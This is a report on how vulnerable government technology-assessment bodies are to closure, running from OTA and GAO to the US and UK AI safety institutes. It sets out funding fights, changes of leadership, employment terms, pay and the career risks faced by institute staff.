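The main threat to the team now comes from GAO's accusation that the Trump administration illegally withheld money Congress appropriated, a dispute that has little to do with technology. In June 2025 a House subcommittee voted to cut GAO's budget by 48%. GAO's head, Gene Dodaro, warned in a letter reported by MeriTalk that the cut would eliminate at least 2,200 jobs and that GAO would lose "highly specialized talent" in science and technology.

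Congress instead kept the budget flat at $811.9 million, but rising costs still forced GAO to shrink. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, Brown (2026), GAO's acting head, asked for 5.9% more money but planned for about 10% fewer staff than at the end of fiscal 2024. Brown gave no separate figure for the science team but listed 44 technology assessments finished or under way since 2019.

The House Appropriations Committee voted 34–28 in May 2026 to cut GAO's budget to $611.9 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026). Senate Republicans proposed $860 million in November. Heller (2026), in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*, reported that GAO still had no permanent head and that temporary government funding would run out on December 11. Moving technology assessment into a large agency gave it more resources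 than a small office could easily get, but also exposed it to disputes involving GAO.

### Attempts to bring back OTA

In 2004 Representatives Rush Holt and Amo Houghton proposed turning GAO's trial program into a formal center with a bipartisan board like OTA's. The bill had supporters in both parties but did not pass, perhaps because of its cost.

The best chance to revive OTA came in 2019. That July, a House committee on modernizing Congress unanimously recommended doing so (Graves and Schuman 2019, *Fact Sheet*). In September, members of both parties introduced a bill to rename the agency the Congressional Office of Technology. The bill would also have made it more responsive to ordinary members and put more emphasis on short studies, addressing common complaints from 1995.

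The House also included $6 million for OTA in its 2020 spending bill for Congress, about a sixth of OTA's last full budget after adjusting for inflation. Senate appropriators offered nothing, praised GAO's new team and said they wanted to see a forthcoming study by the National Academy of Public Administration. The final act contained no money for OTA.

That study recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service instead. The Congressional Research Service says the academy did not evaluate reviving OTA because Congress had been building up GAO's program since 2002. McCord, who had served on the study panel, disputed this at the hearing. He said the panel had considered a revival, but Congress had refused to restore OTA for 25 years, which raised doubts about whether it would support a new one. This was a fair practical point, but by that reasoning, the case for reviving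 OTA weakens the longer Congress goes without doing so.

In May 2025, 34 representatives again asked for $6 million for OTA, according to *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need for Office of Technology Assessment* (Duffany, 2025). OTA has still not reopened. GAO's success has made a revival harder to argue for, because opponents can now point to a working substitute.

### Dismissed scientists reconvene

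Dismissed experts can sometimes finish a job without the government, as former members of the EPA's particulate-matter panel did. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, hosted their meeting near Washington in October 2019, and they worked without pay. A retired director of the EPA's advisory-board office helped run the meeting, which followed the agency's usual procedures and included public comment.

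The panel concluded that the existing limits on fine particles did not protect public health. It recommended lowering the annual limit from 12 micrograms per cubic meter of air to between 8 and 10, and the daily limit from 35 to between 25 and 30. Wheeler kept both limits in December 2020.

The Biden administration reopened the question the next year, appointed several of the dismissed scientists to the new official panel, and put one of them in charge of the clean-air committee. In 2024 the EPA lowered the annual limit to 9 but left the daily limit unchanged. The private review probably helped sustain the argument, but the agency acted only after a change of president and a second official review, which might have reached the same answer without the private one. In November 2025, under President Trump, the EPA asked a federal court to strike down the new limit.

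Outside experts had a quicker effect on vaccine policy. The Vaccine Integrity Project, based at the University of Minnesota, started in April 2025, two months before Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the federal vaccine committee. A foundation set up by Christy Walton, a Walmart heir, paid for it. After June the project took on part of the committee's work, though it was not a regrouping of the dismissed members. In August it presented a review of hundreds of studies of vaccines against COVID-19, flu and RSV, a common respiratory virus. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the review that fall.

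Medical societies used this evidence in their own recommendations, some of which differed from the federal ones. Several states then changed their rules so that pharmacists or insurers could follow the societies' recommendations. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue joint vaccine advice. The main association of health insurers promised that, through the end of 2026, its members would keep covering the vaccines that were recommended as of September 1, 2025.

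Much of the difference between the two cases comes from who had the power to act. Only the EPA can set the national air-quality limits, so the panel had to wait for the agency to change its mind. States regulate pharmacists and many insurance plans, and doctors can follow their professional societies, so vaccine experts had other people to persuade. They could not fully replace the federal committee, because its votes determine which vaccines the government buys for children whose families cannot afford them.

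### What would remain of an AI safety institute

An AI safety institute could leave more usable work than OTA did, because some of what it makes is software. UK AISI released Inspect, a program for testing AI models, in May 2024. Testers can use it to give a model tasks, let the model use tools such as a web browser, and score the results. Its open-source license lets anyone copy and change it, and AI companies and independent testers already use it. If the British government closed the institute, they could keep using Inspect, but someone else would have to update it as models and their interfaces changed.

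| Institute's output | Could outsiders use it the day after a closure? | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect and other open-source tools | Yes | Staff to maintain them |
| Published evaluations and methods | Yes, if the pages stay online or someone has copied them | Tests of newer models |
| Published draft guidance | Yes, as voluntary advice | An office to finish or revise it |
| Private tests involving weapons or hacking | No | Permission to see the questions and answers |
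| Confidential results | No, though the government and developers may keep copies | Public access |
| Testing agreements with companies | No | A new agreement with another tester |

Published evaluations are easy to save, and US copyright law does not restrict copying work by federal employees. Houghton told the House in 1995 that most OTA reports had long shelf lives because the important issues did not go away in one Congress. AI evaluations go out of date more quickly. A report on how well one AI model writes malicious code can lose most of its practical value when the developer releases the next model. The methods behind the test last longer if the institute has published enough detail for others to repeat it.

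Standards could last too, depending on how far the work has gone. The US center has published draft guidance on how developers can reduce the misuse of their models. If the center closed, a company could keep following the draft, and another part of NIST could finish it. A standard that an international standards organization had already adopted would be more likely to last, since that organization could revise it without the center.

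An institute's methods have a better chance of surviving its closure if other institutes have already learned them, as European parliaments had learned OTA's. British and American staff jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024, so each institute had some experience of how the other worked. An institute abroad could keep using shared methods, but it would still need companies' permission to test unreleased models and might not have access to American secrets.

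The US center stopped publishing its evaluations in June 2026, so outsiders can use less of its work. The results may survive in government files, where a successor could find them, but journalists and researchers would have trouble getting them because the US freedom-of-information law exempts classified material and companies' confidential information.

Another body could take over some of the testing. President Trump's June order already gives classified cyber assessments to other agencies, and private groups could test models when companies let them. It would be harder for former institute staff to regroup and continue the work themselves. The EPA's dismissed scientists could finish their review with published studies and a place to meet, but former institute staff would have no right to test an unreleased model or see the classified information that some tests require.

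## What the record implies for a career at a government AI safety body

Job security at an AI safety institute involves four risks: the government may abolish the institute, remove its director, stop its output or dismiss the individual employee. A researcher can lose their job while the institute stays open, or keep it through several changes of director. Many technical staff at UK AISI also face a more predictable problem, because their appointments end after two years unless the government extends them.

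### Abolition, lost leaders, halted work and dismissal

Abolition does the most damage to staff. When Congress closed OTA and the Administrative Conference in 1995, nearly everyone at both lost their jobs, including career civil servants at the conference. People who had another employer to return to, such as the staff on loan to Arthur Carty's office in Canada, did better.

Losing a leader is far more common and seems to harm ordinary staff much less. The US center lost two directors in four months of 2026, and UK AISI had three between the summer of 2025 and August 2026. Both kept testing models, and neither is known to have dismissed staff because the director changed. ABC News reports that the US center "has experienced departures" but doesn't give their number or causes.

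Directors are much more exposed. Accounts differ on how Collin Burns lost the top job at the US center in April. Mitchell reported that the Commerce Department chose someone else while Burns was still onboarding. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign. Either way, someone who had left a company for the post could have lost it within a week.

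A government can also stop a body's output while still paying its staff. The US center stopped publishing its model evaluations in June 2026, and the Cyber Safety Review Board lost its members in the middle of an investigation. Such a halt can hurt a researcher's career, because publications are the main way to show future employers what one can do. An engineer who joined the US center that June could have worked there until November without publishing an evaluation.

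The best evidence on individual dismissal is the mass firing of probationary employees in February 2025, which the US center's staff escaped. The Trump administration fired people mainly because they were easy to dismiss, not because of their subject or performance. The former officials who described the center to the Associated Press this fall asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. Their request is evidence that people fear retaliation, but it doesn't show that any has happened.

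### A four-year stay in numbers

The survival studies allow a rough estimate of the risk of abolition. If a body has the same chance *h* of ending each year, the chance that it ends within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*. Lewis's average for American agencies was 3.8% a year. Rounding that to 4%, a body has a 0.96^4 chance, or about 85%, of lasting four years, so someone who planned to stay that long would have about a 15% chance of seeing it end.

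If we double the annual hazard to 8% for a young body with no statute, the chance that it ends within four years rises to 1 − 0.92^4, or about 28%. The chance that it ends within two years is about 8% with the 4% hazard and 15% with the 8% hazard.

This is an illustration, not a forecast for either institute. Lewis found that agencies without a statute had about twice the hazard of those with one, but the 4% average already includes many agencies without statutes, so doubling it may be too pessimistic. But the British average of 7.4% a year gives 26% over four years even without doubling.

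None of these figures measures the chance of losing a job. Staff sometimes kept working after what Lewis counted as an agency's ending, and the hazard rate excludes people dismissed from agencies that survived.

### Terms at the US center

The US center does not appear to be hiring. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on September 30, 2026, lists six teams but no vacancies. The most recent detailed terms are in notices for earlier vacancies, including NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), which opened that February.

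For that post, NIST offered an appointment that it could extend up to four years without a new competition. It warned that the first year might be a trial period. The job ends with the trial unless the employee receives written certification that keeping them "advances the public interest." The agency may consider its own needs as well as the employee's performance, so good work does not guarantee certification. NIST set the same conditions for a research scientist who would study how people use AI in real workplaces.

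Employees in the trial period lose their jobs unless a manager acts to keep them, whereas under ordinary probation a manager normally has to act to remove someone. That could matter at the center because its acting director, Arvind Raman, also runs all of NIST. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had been sworn in at NIST less than a month before he became the center's acting head.

Earlier vacancies show that colleagues may have different job protection. NIST's *Management and Program Analyst (AI) Job in Washington, DC* (2024) was for a permanent post in AI safety policy. NIST's *Supervisory IT Specialist (AI) Job* (2025), apparently also for the institute, was for a temporary but higher-paid post.

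Permanent posts may also be getting less secure. A June 2026 order (Federal Register, 2026) concerns Schedule Policy/Career, a category meant to make it easier to remove career employees whose work influences policy. It is unclear whether the category covers anyone at the center. An engineer who builds tests seems less likely to be covered than an analyst who drafts guidance for the government.

### Terms at UK AISI

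UK AISI has hired many specialists without the open competition that British civil-service jobs normally require. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that the institute was recruiting people used to companies that take about a week from application to onboarding. The commission, which regulates civil-service hiring, agreed to exceptions as long as the institute interviewed candidates thoroughly and reported whom it appointed.

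These exceptions help the institute hire quickly, but the jobs are temporary. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people appointed to the institute on senior pay, all for 24 months, including its head of alignment and its chief information security officer. The list covers only highly paid staff and omits some names for confidentiality, so it doesn't show what share of the institute's staff is temporary. For less senior posts, the Civil Service Commission (2024) lets departments make such appointments for up to two years in most circumstances.

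The institute reported the 15 appointments between April and October 2025, so most of them probably run out in 2027. *Exceptions* requires the Civil Service Commission to approve any extension at this pay level, although there is also a route for making suitable people permanent. Unless the government extends the appointments or makes people permanent, the institute could lose much of its senior technical team in one year without anyone deciding to shrink it.

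Existing civil servants have a safer way to join. According to *Research Scientist, AISI*, the AI Security Institute's notice for one recruitment round, they could join on loan, on terms agreed by their two departments, including the grade to which they would return.

| Term | US center | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Length of technical appointments | Extendable up to four years in recent notices | Often 24 months |
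| Advertised pay | $121,785–$197,200 in February 2026 | £65,000–£145,000 in September 2026 |
| Nationality | US citizens only | Almost any for technical posts |
| Visa sponsorship | Not applicable | Available for some posts |
| Place of work | In person, in Washington or San Francisco | Mostly London, partly from home |
| Security checks | Suitability check and drug test | Basic check; high-level clearance for some posts |

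The two pay scales have nearly the same maximum, since £145,000 is roughly $195,000. Companies pay AI experts much more, as Michael Kratsios told Congress in July, and can also offer shares.

British pay also has an unusual structure. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, a job notice for researchers who try to break AI models' safeguards, lists a top salary made up of £74,605 in base pay and a £70,395 technical allowance. The government's 28.97% pension contribution applies only to the base, so it is about 15% of the total salary. A permanent employee who moved to an ordinary civil-service post after a closure would probably lose the allowance, which is almost half their pay. The right to look for another post in the department therefore protects a machine-learning engineer less than it protects most civil servants.

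Some jobs also depend on a security clearance. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* makes employment conditional on getting and keeping a clearance that typically requires about ten years' residence in Britain. Someone who lost that clearance could lose the job even if the institute was thriving.

### Limits on the next job

US center staff must disclose their finances within 30 days of starting and every year after that. Federal law generally forbids employees to work on matters that affect their own investments, so a recruit from an AI company may have to sell their shares or avoid working on that company's models. After leaving the center, staff may work for an AI company, but they generally may not represent it before the government on a specific matter they handled as officials. This could prevent someone who tested a company's models under an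 agreement with the center from doing some of the work the company most wanted to hire them for.

Britain's Business Appointment Rules can require departing officials to get approval before taking certain outside jobs, and the government can attach conditions such as a waiting period. The Civil Service Commission was due to begin giving independent advice on these rules in October 2025, according to its *New Recruitment Principles Training Workshops*.

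Political attention can restrict a career move even if the rules allow it. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reports that Clifford, who drew up Britain's AI strategy, gave up the chair of Aria, a public research-funding agency, in September after a member of Parliament raised a conflict of interest over his new job at Anthropic. Clifford was not on UK AISI's staff, and he kept the Anthropic job, but his case suggests that people who move between government and AI companies can expect questions.

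### Where the leaders went

Nearly all the known job moves since 2025 were made by senior leaders. CSIS (2026), a Washington think tank, announced Chris Fall's appointment in October, 12 weeks after news broke that he had resigned from the US center. In Britain, Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont had replaced Oliver Ilott in 2025. By June 2026, Ilott held a more senior post in the science department, according to the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, the advertisement for Beaumont's permanent successor. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported in August that Beaumont was returning to GCHQ, the intelligence agency.

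| Person | Post | Next known job |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | First director of the US institute, to February 2025 | Anthropic |
| Chris Fall | Director of the US center, April–July 2026 | Vice president at CSIS |
| Oliver Ilott | Director of UK AISI, to 2025 | Director general in the science department |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director of UK AISI, 2025–26 | GCHQ |

All four found good jobs, but they would probably have done so anyway. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* lists Fall's earlier posts at the Energy Department, the Office of Naval Research, the White House science office and MITRE, a large research nonprofit, so three months at the center can't have added much to that record.

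There is even less evidence about researchers and engineers. The AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, lists Geoffrey Irving as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director, but does not include what they did next. Neither institute seems to have published figures on where its staff go. As with OTA, the people who are easy to trace are the most likely to have done well.

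### Federal scientists dismissed in 2025

Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of what happened to the federal scientists dismissed in 2025. The 9.9% fall in federal employment that Eos reported covers every occupation and includes people who retired or resigned. Early in the year, many accepted an offer to resign but stay on the payroll until the end of September, which was far more generous than the 60 days OTA's staff received.

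In September 2025 Judge William Alsup in California held that the government's personnel office had unlawfully directed the mass firing of probationary employees. He did not order agencies to take them back, partly because many had found other jobs and many of their old posts no longer existed. He was describing thousands of employees in general, not reporting a survey of scientists, and a new job may pay less or have nothing to do with a person's research. Still, the ruling shows that winning in court months later may not restore a career. The scientists who won their case against the EPA in 2020 did not get their committee seats back either.

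### Two readings of the evidence

The hopeful reading is that expertise and contacts gained in government transfer well, and that even a short stay can matter. OTA's managers wrote that their staff had generally found good positions, as have the AI institute leaders whose later jobs can be traced. Irving, who had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, argued in *Why I joined AISI* that coordination on AI is important and that too few people work on it.

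Testing AI models also suits short appointments better than OTA's work did. An OTA assessment usually took one to two years, so an analyst on a two-year contract might finish only one. UK AISI's red team can find a weakness in a model and help the developer fix it before release. This may take weeks, so someone who stays two years could do useful work even if the institute closed right after they left.

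A more pessimistic reading of the record focuses on what closures do to teams and specialties. Nobody reassembled OTA's staff, and people who put off job-hunting to finish their reports tended to take longer to find work. AI evaluators may also have to join a company whose models they used to test if they want to keep testing unreleased models.

A closure probably does the most harm to staff with little savings or an insecure right to stay in the country. No study of these closures compares staff by wealth or immigration status, so this is an inference from the terms of employment. A worker on a British sponsored visa who loses the job usually has about 60 days to find another sponsor, change visa or leave. The US center avoids the visa problem by hiring only citizens. UK AISI can hire talented people from almost anywhere, but a closure would harm some of them more than their colleagues.

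Both readings can be true because they mostly describe different people. The hopeful evidence comes mainly from directors and senior analysts, while the pessimistic reading applies most to junior staff, whose careers hardly anyone has recorded. The cases suggest that having an employer to return to matters a great deal. Carty's borrowed staff had one, unlike OTA's analysts, though this compares only two offices. Nobody can say how long the institute will last, but an applicant can find out before accepting a job whether it comes with a right of return and when the appointment ends.
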